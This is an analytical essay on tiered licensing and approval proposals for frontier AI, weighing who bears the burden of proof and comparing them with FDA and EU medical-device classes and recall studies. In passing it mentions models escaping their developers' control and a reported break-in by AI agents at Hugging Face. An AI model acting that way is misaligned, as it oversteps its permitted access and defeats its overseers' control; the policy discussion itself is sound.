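Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must prepare a report on its risks and safeguards for the AI Office. The company does not need the Office's permission to release the model, so it still makes the first judgement that the risk is acceptable. The Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

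These powers change the incentives of a company that has claimed too much, because a regulator can now use the test results to question a safety margin that the company set generously in its own favour. But the regulator would judge whether the company's assessment was adequate, usually after people had started using the model. In Europe the developer must supply the evidence, though it can launch the model before any authority has accepted that evidence.

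## Proposals to license or approve AI training by tier

Unlike the European Union, the United States relies mostly on promises. In September 2026, six technology executives and President Trump signed an AI accord that AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes as voluntary. Members of Congress, campaign groups and some AI companies have drafted firmer rules, but Congress had passed none by early December.

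The proposals differ in how much more a developer must show as its models become more capable, and at least as much in who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. The mildest would mainly require disclosure, while the strictest would forbid some training runs regardless of the evidence.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, has sponsors from both parties, the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. It covers any developer that has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or has started to. Its tiers sort these developers by money:

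- Every frontier developer must report serious safety incidents and publish a report on the abilities, restrictions and risks of each new model.
- A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework that meets federal minimums and hire an independent auditor every year.
- A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, must also retain an independent verification organisation, which assesses its safety measures continuously.

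Both the revenue and the spending conditions must hold. A company that had spent $5 billion on a frontier model but earned nothing yet would stay in the lowest tier and need no audit. A model's abilities never move its developer up a tier. The bill allows officials to raise the thresholds but not lower them, so the thresholds could not fall if dangerous abilities became cheaper to build. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 proposed starting with a compute threshold and later replacing it with thresholds based on capability, because the company expects dangerous models to need less computation over time.

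The FRONTIER Act's definition of acceptable risk does set a standard that rises with potential harm. Verifiers must judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", defined as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This is very nearly the rule that approval makes sense only when the probability of harm is below B / (B + H), where B is the benefit if the model is safe and H is the damage if it is not. If a verifier expects benefits of $100 billion and damage of $1 trillion, the model passes if the chance of harm is below about 9%. If the damage would be $10 trillion, the chance must be below about 1%.

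The definition has the same weaknesses as the formula. It allows a more profitable model to carry more risk, even if the people who would die would not share in the profits. Verifiers would also have to forecast a model's benefits to the whole economy, a skill that safety testers are not hired for. The bill does not specify how sure a verifier must be of its estimates.

The bill licenses the verifier instead of the model. To get a licence, an organisation must show that it is independent of the AI industry, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce must find its plan adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach the acceptable level. It loses the licence if a model it has verified falls short, unless it had identified the failure and recommended adequate corrections that the developer did not make. A cautious verifier would therefore put its doubts in writing, but it cannot itself hold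 back a release. If it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

Later regulations would settle how deeply verifiers must look. They could use the AI Assurance Levels that Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The levels run from AAL-1, an audit of a system over a limited period, to AAL-4, continuous verification designed to hold up against deception. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The levels grade how much confidence an audit deserves, so a law that required higher levels at higher capability tiers would have a rising standard of proof. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which Brundage leads, wants mandatory audits for all frontier developers.

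### Must the government prove danger, or the developer safety?

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out the limits on this power. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, but it expires after 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it with a new finding. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has the burden of justifying the order.

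No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds. That limit would conflict with another bipartisan bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Kyler (2026), in *Reining in AI is a world-wide effort*, the act would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order the slowdown or shutdown of a model that threatens catastrophic harm.

A draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress would require more of the government. The law firm Baker Botts summarises it in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Officials could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from biological weapons, cyberattacks or models that escape their developers' control. The Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal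 judge in Washington for an order blocking the model.

Under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary can stop a model and then defend the decision, while under Anthropic's draft the model keeps running until a judge agrees to stop it. If the danger is a cyberattack that spreads within hours, waiting even a few days for a judge's order could make it useless.

Prior approval puts the burden of proof on the developer, who may not begin until an authority has accepted its evidence. Suppose that after testing, reviewers think there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. A judge applying the ordinary civil standard would let the developer continue, since the government has not shown that danger is more likely than not. A regulator that required 99% confidence in safety would refuse. Both would stop a model with a 60% chance of being dangerous and allow one with a 0.5% chance, but they would disagree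 about every model between 1% and 50%. That is a wide range for a technology that its own developers have trouble predicting.

There is a serious case for putting the burden of proof on the government rather than the developer. A mistaken order could cut off millions of users and cost a company billions of dollars, and an official might issue one out of spite or under pressure from a competitor. Courts usually expect the state to justify stopping someone from doing business. If no developer could meet the standard, requiring prior approval would amount to a ban that Congress had never voted for.

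But developers hold most of the evidence. Anthropic's draft partly addresses this by having outside evaluators review each developer and report imminent risks to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. The requirement that danger be "near-term" is a harder problem. A training run that will produce a dangerous model in six months creates no near-term danger today, but today is the easiest time to stop it. By the time the danger is near, the weights exist and someone may have stolen them. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents AI companies have reported caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. A judge would consider risk as well as past damage, but even the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face probably would not have met this test.

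### Requiring models to pass tests

Between these positions are proposals that make testing compulsory before release. Some require only that a model be tested, which is a much weaker rule than requiring it to pass. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on one such framework. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, would have to evaluate every frontier model before release but could not block one. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute points out that this requirement works only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. It also suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories, a government team might be quicker and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

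The rule for missed deadlines effectively decides who bears the burden of proof. If the agency runs out of time, the model is either released or held back, and the party that benefits from delay has little reason to hurry. An underfunded agency would make the CAISI framework nearly meaningless. Under prior approval, the same agency would delay every model, including the safe ones.

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would require models to pass an evaluation before public release. If testers found dangerous abilities, the developer would have to add adequate safeguards. On 16 September, the group and allies including Consumer Reports and Common Cause wrote to Senate leaders, asking Congress to let the government, not the companies, set binding safety standards (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

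Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has moved towards this position in his own writing, if not in his company's bill. In June he wrote that governments should block or reverse the release of models that do not meet high safety standards, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports. On 30 November he went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation:

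- Developers would assess risks when they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as at release.
- Government testers or licensed third parties would test and audit models.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access close to that of employees.
- Developers would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successor.
- Permission to train or deploy would depend on safety keeping up with capability.

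The last principle comes closest to a standard of proof that rises with capability. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on the essay, authorities could stop the training or deployment of a model that reaches a given level of capability without meeting the safety and security standards for that level. Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026) describes thresholds that would themselves block models that lack matching gains in safety. These descriptions could place the burden of proof differently. When the evidence is inconclusive, the developer could continue if an official has to find that the model falls short, but not if the threshold stops the run until the developer shows the gains.

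It is also unclear what would count as a matching gain. Parekh notes that Amodei credits OpenAI for its perplexity measure of capability, but nobody has a comparable measure of safety. A regulator might be able to show that a new model is twice as far past a threshold as the last one, but not that the safety evidence is twice as good. Someone would have to list the claims a developer must support at each level of capability and decide how much doubt to allow about each claim.

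The waiting period handles uncertainty differently, by giving people time to gather evidence. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. The developer does not have to prove anything and can go ahead when the period ends unless the agency acts, so the agency has the burden of finding a problem. Anthropic is trying a voluntary period of 14 days, during which it will not use a newly trained frontier model for research on making later models more capable, though it may use the model for safety work. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, called the proposed periods "too fast", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

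Common Dreams also quotes Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at LawAI, who agreed with much of the essay but told readers to judge Anthropic by its lobbying. He pointed out that the company had supported only one federal bill, which attempted none of the things the essay recommends. His criticism is fair on the burden of proof. Under the October draft, the government must convince a judge that catastrophe is near, while the essay would let it stop a model for lacking adequate safeguards. Amodei has promised to make advocating for his principles a top priority, so whether Anthropic supports or opposes a bill containing them would settle the argument.

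*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned policy paper from November, would move the grading from companies to the government. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define AI hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They would base the levels on the government's nuclear hazard categories and laboratory biosafety levels, test them against real incidents, and publish them within six months.

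Federal examiners inside the companies would then check whether safeguards match each model's level. The paper proposes "the more dangerous the AI, the stronger the safeguards", but it does not specify how sure an examiner must be that the safeguards work, or whether an examiner could refuse permission for a training run. The government would do much of the work of proof, since it would define the hazard and inspect the safeguards, while companies would have to give it access to their facilities and models.

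### Licences to train

The campaign group ControlAI wants developers to need permission before they start. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes an independent federal agency that would issue three kinds of licence.

Developers would need a training licence for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. They would have to give the agency detailed plans for reducing risk during development and use, including procedures for shutting down a system that poses an unacceptable risk. Operators of data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ FLOP a second would need a compute licence, and would have to track their hardware and verify their customers' identities. A data centre at that limit would take a little over three years to complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run, so the agency would know about most data centres long before they could be used to train a licensable model. Developers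 who build products on a licensed model would need an application licence and would have to declare each product's purpose. Approval would be automatic for products that closely resemble ones already licensed and add no significant capability.

The training licence would require the same kind of plan for a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP as for one trained with a hundred times as much. ControlAI bases its strictest limits on ability instead, with outright bans that apply even to models below the compute threshold. AI must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks, escape its designated environment, or improve or develop other AI systems. ControlAI evidently means to allow "unbounded" AI only with a robust safety case, though a drafting error reverses the rule's meaning.

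The rule against AI developing AI would greatly disrupt current practice. Claude already writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). ControlAI's agency would have to distinguish a model that helps engineers write software from a model that develops AI. At a company whose software is AI, much of the work fits both descriptions.

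Anthony Aguirre defines the tiers in more detail in the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*, an essay that the Future of Life Institute published in 2025. He sorts systems by whether they are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight. It has strong generality if it can do a wide range of tasks it wasn't specifically trained to do, and strong intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best. Aguirre counts GPT-4 as strong only in generality, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as strong in intelligence but not in generality.

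| Tier | What puts a system there | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three traits | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case that national authorities approve |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with the developer's national authority | A safety case showing that the risk of major harm is below authorised levels, plus independent safety audits |
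| RT-3 | Strong in all three | The national authority approves a safety and security plan | A safety case guaranteeing that bound, plus requirements such as controllability, a permanent kill switch and alignment with human values |
| RT-4 | Also exceeds 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ FLOP a second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The developer bears the burden of proof from RT-2 upwards. At RT-3, the developer must seek approval before training as well as before deployment, and its safety case must "guarantee" a limit on risk that it only has to establish at RT-2. Aguirre does not give a number for the authorised level of risk. For deployment at RT-2, he requires approval from national authorities wherever people can use the model, so one country could refuse a model that another had accepted.

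Counting traits is a rough way to measure danger. Aguirre gives MuZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess, Go and video games, as an example of both strong generality and strong intelligence. That puts it in RT-2 at least, so it would need registration before training and a safety case before release. A system strong only in intelligence, such as one that designs toxic molecules extremely well, would stay in RT-1 and could be trained without telling anyone.

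Aguirre proposes enforcing the tiers partly through liability. Developers of highly general, capable and autonomous systems would be strictly liable for harm, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. A developer could avoid strict liability by persuading an agency or an accredited auditor with a safety case, or by showing that it stayed well below the compute limits. This also puts the burden of proof on the developer, but lets it accept the financial risk instead of supplying evidence. That option works poorly for the worst cases, because no company could pay the damages for a catastrophe that killed millions of people.

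Above RT-3, a developer can't get an exemption from its national regulator. The prohibition lasts until countries agree to lift the compute cap, and Aguirre suggests that an international agency might raise it if safety reached something like the level of provable guarantees. Such guarantees come from formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program cannot violate a specification. Nobody can yet specify "does not harm people" for a general-purpose model, let alone prove that the model meets that specification.

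Another proposal sets two compute thresholds. Above the lower one, government or international inspectors would oversee the training run. They would use a fixed share of the run's computation to test for dangerous abilities, and could pause the run on evidence that the model was becoming too dangerous for the precautions in place. The developer could appeal. Above the upper threshold, the run would be illegal by default. The developer could get an exception only if its safety case convinced a supermajority of an international board of experts and the representatives of every participating country also agreed. The burden of proof therefore shifts from the inspectors to the developer at the upper threshold.

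A vote can work as a standard of proof. Suppose the board has nine experts, each of whom would approve a run if they thought the chance of disaster was below 1%, and approval takes six votes. The run goes ahead only if the expert who is sixth most confident in its safety is satisfied, whereas under a simple majority the fifth would be enough. The requirement for unanimity among countries is far stricter but less connected to evidence, because it lets the most reluctant government block a run, possibly for reasons unrelated to safety.

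Under this design, both thresholds would also rise slightly every day on a published schedule, which avoids a sudden jump in capability at the end of a pause. If researchers found ways to train equally capable models with less computation, the experts could vote to lower the thresholds quickly. The FRONTIER Act allows its thresholds only to rise.

### Who gains from an approval regime

A common objection is that licences protect the companies that already have them. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, raised it in response to Amodei's essay. According to Freedom Bunker, he argued that frontier laboratories can afford large legal teams, and that regulation aimed only at them lets them write the rules and keep everyone else out.

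Supporters can answer that most of these proposals exempt small companies. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's June framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and have either yearly AI revenue over $500 million or a yearly AI research budget over $1 billion. A startup that builds an app on someone else's model would not be covered. But a startup that wants to compete at the frontier would face the full requirements just as it began to threaten the incumbents, which would already have the staff, records and relationships with regulators needed for approval.

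The bill Anthropic drafted in 2026 points to a different kind of influence, in which an incumbent may care more about a lenient regulator than about a high barrier to entry. It included only a narrow power to block models, which helps any company already on the market and does little to keep newcomers out. Amodei's essay proposes a useful safeguard against lenient regulation. Companies would remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they had followed the AI rules, so approval would not give them legal immunity.

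Le Pogam also complained that Amodei discussed aligning AI at length but said nothing about aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. Political discretion is a real risk because an administration could block a company it disliked, or too readily approve models it wanted for economic or military reasons. AP reports that President Trump has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry. Americans for Responsible Innovation therefore wants the consequences for breaking the rules not to be "subject to political whims".

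Several of the drafts guard against this. ControlAI's agency would have Senate-confirmed commissioners from both parties, serving staggered terms. The FRONTIER Act would require each emergency order to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and would require a copy to be sent to Congress. Requiring a stated basis and conditions does the most to limit discretion, because a court can compare the official's reasons with the evidence and a company can try to meet the conditions. Without stated conditions, the official can reject any new evidence as insufficient, and no one can show that the decision is wrong.

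A strict approval regime that Trump opposed would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override his veto. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects Democrats to hold 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats in the new Congress, so at least 11 Republican senators and perhaps 40 Republican representatives would have to join them. Wiblin thinks narrower measures might get that many votes, such as a rule that companies must fix the security of their model weights before they train more powerful models. That would be a form of prior approval limited to a single claim, which security experts can test far more readily than a claim about what a model will do.

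A serious objection comes from people who want stricter rules. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that case-by-case regulation will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be. According to Common Dreams, they expect "safety-washing or regulatory capture", in which companies carry on as before with official approval. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports but does not see how to write a requirement that a determined company could not game. He notes that Anthropic already prepares one safety document to comply with California's law and keeps its own policy alongside it.

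Defenders of approval can reply that imperfect tests still catch some dangerous models, and that approval creates a false sense of security only if people overestimate what it means. This is a good argument for requiring approval of today's models. It is weaker for the top tier, where a single wrong approval could cause irreversible harm and regulators have the least experience.

### When no evidence is enough

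Some proposals would ban certain AI systems outright instead of licensing them. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had established safeguards. Evidence could in principle help to end the pause, but not the ban. In terms of the decision rule, the ban's supporters treat the harm H as so large that the acceptable probability is effectively zero.

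The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Scientific consensus is a demanding but familiar standard, which governments rely on for vaccines and climate policy. It usually forms after years of published results that other scientists have checked. But the experiments needed to settle whether superintelligence is safe may require building it, which the prohibition would prevent. Consensus would then have to come from theory and from work on weaker models. The statement requires public support as a form of consent, not as evidence of safety, on the principle that people who would share the danger should have a say in whether to accept it.

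Amodei rejects bans and pauses as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz says the essay doesn't explain why Amodei believes this, or why he trusts Anthropic to notice in time if it were false. He wants a much better safety case from Anthropic. He also asks Amodei to say whether he would want a pause if every relevant party joined, since the argument about authoritarian states would then no longer apply.

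A ban also raises questions of proof. Nobody can be certain before a training run whether the model will surpass human abilities, so an official would have to decide which runs come too close to that level. If the government must show that a run will produce superintelligence, a developer can continue until it has nearly built it. If the developer must show that a run will not, it has to make the case for every large run that the finished model will fall short of the forbidden level, with a margin for errors in its predictions. Casar and Sanders would face the same choice about the burden of proof as the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, and a mistake in the developer's favour would do far more harm.

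## Medical devices: more evidence for riskier classes

A company that wants to sell a new kind of pacemaker in the United States must first get permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), much as an AI developer would need permission under the stricter proposals. If the company's evidence is inconclusive, it cannot sell the pacemaker. A company with a new tongue depressor can usually start selling without permission. Congress set up this graded system in 1976, so researchers have had decades to study how well it works.

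### The same test in every class

*Classification of devices intended for human use*, a section of the U.S. Code, puts each type of device in one of three classes according to what it takes to control the risk. Class I devices need only general controls, which are rules for all devices on matters such as registration, labelling and manufacturing quality. Class II devices also need special controls, such as performance standards, patient registries or monitoring after sale. A device belongs in Class III if officials know too little to say that these controls would be enough, and the device supports life, is important for preventing impairment, or could pose an unreasonable risk of injury. It then needs premarket approval (PMA), which requires the company to prove its case to the FDA before selling the device.

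*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) gives typical examples of each device class and its route to market.

| Class | Example | Usual route | What the company usually shows before sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Tongue depressor | Exempt from review | Nothing |
| II | Powered wheelchair | 510(k) clearance | The device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often through laboratory tests |
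| III | Implantable pacemaker | Premarket approval | The device itself is safe and effective, through clinical trials |

Devices in every class, from tongue depressors to pacemakers, need "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness. The statute attaches no percentage to that phrase and does not require more assurance for Class III than for Class I. Riskier classes instead require stronger kinds of evidence and receive closer scrutiny. FDA staff or an accredited outside reviewer compares a Class II device with an existing one. For a Class III device, the agency examines the company's own studies and can consult a panel of outside experts. In effect, Congress adopted the fixed-standard view from the first section.

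The accepted risk can still vary because officials must weigh a device's probable benefit to health against its probable risk of injury. A heart pump for dying patients can carry risks that would rule out a cosmetic implant.

The law also counts missing information against the company only when the stakes are high. If officials lack the information to judge whether controls would be enough, a device that supports life or could pose an unreasonable risk goes into Class III, while a device with neither feature can stay in Class I.

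Even in Class III, a company and the FDA can negotiate over evidence. The statute calls for well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones "where appropriate", but lets the agency accept other valid scientific evidence. The FDA may request only the minimum information needed, and must consider whether monitoring after sale could replace some of the data it would otherwise want before sale. A company planning an application can request a meeting, and the FDA must specify in writing within 30 days after the meeting what type of evidence would show effectiveness. That answer generally binds the agency, so the company knows what kind of proof it needs before it pays for a trial.

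### Clearance by comparison

Any type of device that was not on sale before 28 May 1976 starts in Class III. Most companies avoid staying there by getting clearance under section 510(k) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The company must show that its device is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use. If their technological characteristics differ, the company must also show that its device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety.

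If no predicate exists, a company can use the De Novo route to ask the FDA to place a device of low to moderate risk in Class I or II. A company that proposes Class II must also draft the special controls. The statute gives the FDA 120 days to decide. Once the FDA has classified the device, competitors can use it as a predicate, so they have much less to prove than the first company did.

Nearly all devices take these routes. According to Dubin and colleagues, from 2008 to 2017 the FDA cleared an average of 2,825 devices a year through 510(k) and gave original premarket approval to an average of 31.

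Clearance by comparison can let small differences add up. Suppose each new device in a line fails 5% more often than the one before, a gap too small for a laboratory comparison to detect. After ten generations, the newest device fails 63% more often than the first, although every comparison looked satisfactory.

The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a review requested by the FDA, identified a more basic problem with the 510(k) process. The original predicates were devices on sale before 1976, and nobody had systematically assessed whether each one was safe and effective, so a finding of equivalence to one of them proved little about a new device. Congress had intended 510(k) as a short-term measure while the FDA classified the devices already on the market. The report concluded that 510(k) could not become a real test of safety and effectiveness as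 long as the standard was equivalence to any earlier device. It recommended replacing the process for Class II devices once the FDA had gathered enough information to design something better.

The committee also noted that about 15% of the Class II and III submissions decided in fiscal years 2005 to 2007 involved new technological characteristics, and that the FDA found about 99.5% of these substantially equivalent. The 99.5% excludes submissions that never reached a decision, so it overstates how easy the process was. Even so, a company with a novel design probably had little reason to fear rejection on these grounds.

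The committee was less critical of the devices themselves. It did not believe there was a public health crisis, and said that long use in clinics gave some confidence in older devices, but it found too little information to draw firm conclusions about whether the devices were safe. It was more critical of the incentives. The 510(k) route is faster and cheaper than premarket approval and brings fewer obligations after sale, and the size of that gap encourages companies to use it. When requirements rise steeply from one tier to the next, a company has a strong reason to argue that its product belongs one tier lower.

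The FDA kept 510(k), and even some of the most innovative devices now use it. The agency's Breakthrough Devices Program speeds up the review of devices that may treat or diagnose very serious conditions better than existing devices do. Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls* (2026) reports that a notable share of the program's authorised devices came through 510(k), which usually involves no clinical trial, and that recalls have affected about one in ten of all the program's devices authorised so far. A new use of sensors or software can be both a breakthrough and substantially equivalent to an older device, though the combination is odd.

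### Europe's four classes and the international model

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, sorts devices into four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Its 22 rules assign a class based on features such as how long a device stays in the body, how invasive it is, whether it is powered and which organs it touches. Hearing aids fall in IIa, lung ventilators in IIb and heart valves in III.

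As in the United States, the basic requirement is the same in each class, but the checking becomes more thorough as the class rises. A device must be safe and effective, and its risks must be acceptable weighed against its benefits. The maker of a simple Class I device declares that it complies. Above that, a notified body examines the evidence. Notified bodies are organisations, many of them private companies, designated by national authorities, and the manufacturer chooses and pays one. In Class IIa, the body checks the technical documentation for a sample device from each broad category, and in Class IIb for a sample from each narrower group. It checks the documentation for every Class III device and nearly every Class IIb implant. For most Class III implants, it must also consult a panel of EU experts on the clinical evidence, although it can depart from the panel's advice if it explains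 why.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national regulators founded in 2011, has a model classification that it inherited from an earlier body, the Global Harmonization Task Force. The model sorts devices by risk into four classes, from A (such as tongue depressors) through B (hypodermic needles) and C (lung ventilators) to D (heart valves). It recommends more demanding checks for higher classes, but no regulator has to adopt it.

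In 2014 the forum added a separate grid for software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a physical device. Its categories run from I to IV and depend on how ill the patient is and what the software's output is for.

| Patient's situation | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical decisions | Software informs clinical decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
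| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

A program that diagnoses strokes from brain scans would be in category IV. One that only moved suspicious scans to the front of a doctor's queue would be driving decisions, which would put it in category III. One that gathered treatment guidelines for a doctor treating a stroke would be in category II. The illness is the same in all three cases, but the category falls as the doctor relies less on the software.

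The grid measures how much depends on a program's output, not how often the output is wrong, so a company cannot move its stroke program out of category IV by making it more accurate. The company shows accuracy through its evidence, and a companion document from 2017 treats independent review of that evidence as more important in the higher categories.

### One hip in two systems

A common kind of hip replacement has a metal ball that turns inside a plastic cup. Smith & Nephew, a British manufacturer, submitted several of these hips to the FDA through the 510(k) process. The FDA's letter, *Smith & Nephew Hip Systems*, lists them as Class II devices that are substantially equivalent to devices already on sale. The EU's rule on implants puts total joint replacements in Class III. The international model has no special rule for joints, so its general rule for long-term implants puts a hip in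 Class C, the third of four classes.

The classes differ because the American one depends on whether officials know enough about a type of device to write special controls for it, and surgeons have decades of experience with metal and plastic hips. The EU class depends on what the implant is and where it goes, so a familiar design does not lower it. The American system also separates hips by material. The FDA's *Product Classification* database lists hips with ceramic bearings in Class III, with premarket approval required, while the EU would put both kinds of hip in the same class.

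A higher class does not guarantee stronger proof. The EU regulation requires clinical investigations for Class III devices and implants, but exempts some, including modified versions of a company's own earlier product. In the United States, a Class II hip implant can also need clinical data if officials think a design change calls for it. These differences complicate any agreement between states, because regulators comparing their tiers would have to compare the evidence behind each one as well as the labels.

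### What recalls can show

*Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process* (Zuckerman and colleagues, 2011) used recalls, in which a company corrects or withdraws a product, to test whether devices that needed less proof to reach the market cause more trouble. It examined the 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 of devices that the FDA judged could cause serious health problems or death. Eighty of the devices (71%) had reached the market through 510(k) and 21 (19%) through premarket approval, while eight (7%) had been exempt from review. The researchers concluded that the system needed reform.

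The figures are alarming, but they do not compare the risk of the two routes, because 510(k) devices greatly outnumber the others. To make that comparison, Dubin and colleagues studied 28,556 devices that reached the market between 2008 and 2017 through either 510(k) clearance or original premarket approval. They followed the devices until the end of 2019 and adjusted for how long each had been on the market.

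| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Recalled at least once | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| Recalled in the most serious category | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| Estimated chance of any recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |

At any given time on the market, a device with premarket approval was 2.7 times as likely to have its first recall as one cleared through the 510(k) process, and 7.3 times as likely to have its first recall in the most serious category. The researchers had expected the opposite.

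This does not show that premarket approval fails. Class III contains the devices most likely to kill someone if they go wrong, and doctors and officials watch them more closely. Suppose that without any review a pacemaker would have a 20% chance of a serious recall and a wheelchair would have a 1% chance. If approval cut the pacemaker's chance to 5%, it would remove three-quarters of the risk, but the pacemaker would still be five times as likely as the wheelchair to have a serious recall. To measure the effect of requiring more evidence, researchers would need to compare similar devices that had faced different requirements.

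Dubin and colleagues also note that recalls depend on people reporting faults, and that the FDA admits its reports may be incomplete or inaccurate. They add that the FDA lets companies change approved devices through supplements, which can rest on weak clinical data. The study counted only the original approvals, so a recall caused by a later change still counted against the original device.

*Premarket Clinical Evidence Strength and Recalls of High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) examined 193 Class III therapeutic devices that received premarket approval from 2014 to 2023. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) reports that 35.2% of them had a serious recall by July 2025. Half of the recalls came more than 2.6 years after approval, while the main trials had typically followed patients for only six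 to nine months, which is too short to reveal a part that wears out in its third year.

Trial design did matter for the most serious recalls, which affected 33.3% of devices whose main study had no control group, 12.4% of those whose control group came from outside the study, and 6.3% of those with a control group in the same trial. This pattern suggests that stronger proof helps, but only 20 devices had such recalls, so a few more or fewer could change the percentages considerably. Most of the other characteristics studied did not predict recalls, and the researchers concluded that regulators need better monitoring after approval.

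Many companies have won approval with weak trials. An earlier analysis cited by Dubin and colleagues found that only 27% of the studies behind approved heart devices were randomised. Researchers have begun to find related problems in software. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) studied 903 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised, and found that those with missing information about clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. The missing information may not cause the recalls, since careless companies may both document their studies badly and make worse products.

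### Approved first in Europe or America

Before the current regulation, the EU required less proof than the United States for many new high-risk devices. According to Medical Xpress' *Medical device regulation in the EU and US needs urgent reform* (2016), a device could go on sale in Europe if it performed "as intended" and was likely to be safe. The United States also required reasonable assurance that a Class III device was effective before approving it. Many companies therefore launched in Europe first, which gave researchers a way to compare the two standards.

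*Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) tracked safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016 for 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that the EU had approved between 2005 and 2010. Alerts or recalls affected 27% of the devices approved first in the EU (62 of 232) and 14% of those approved first in the US (11 of 77). After adjustment for factors such as device type and company size, the EU-first devices had an estimated 2.9 times the rate of safety problems (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2).

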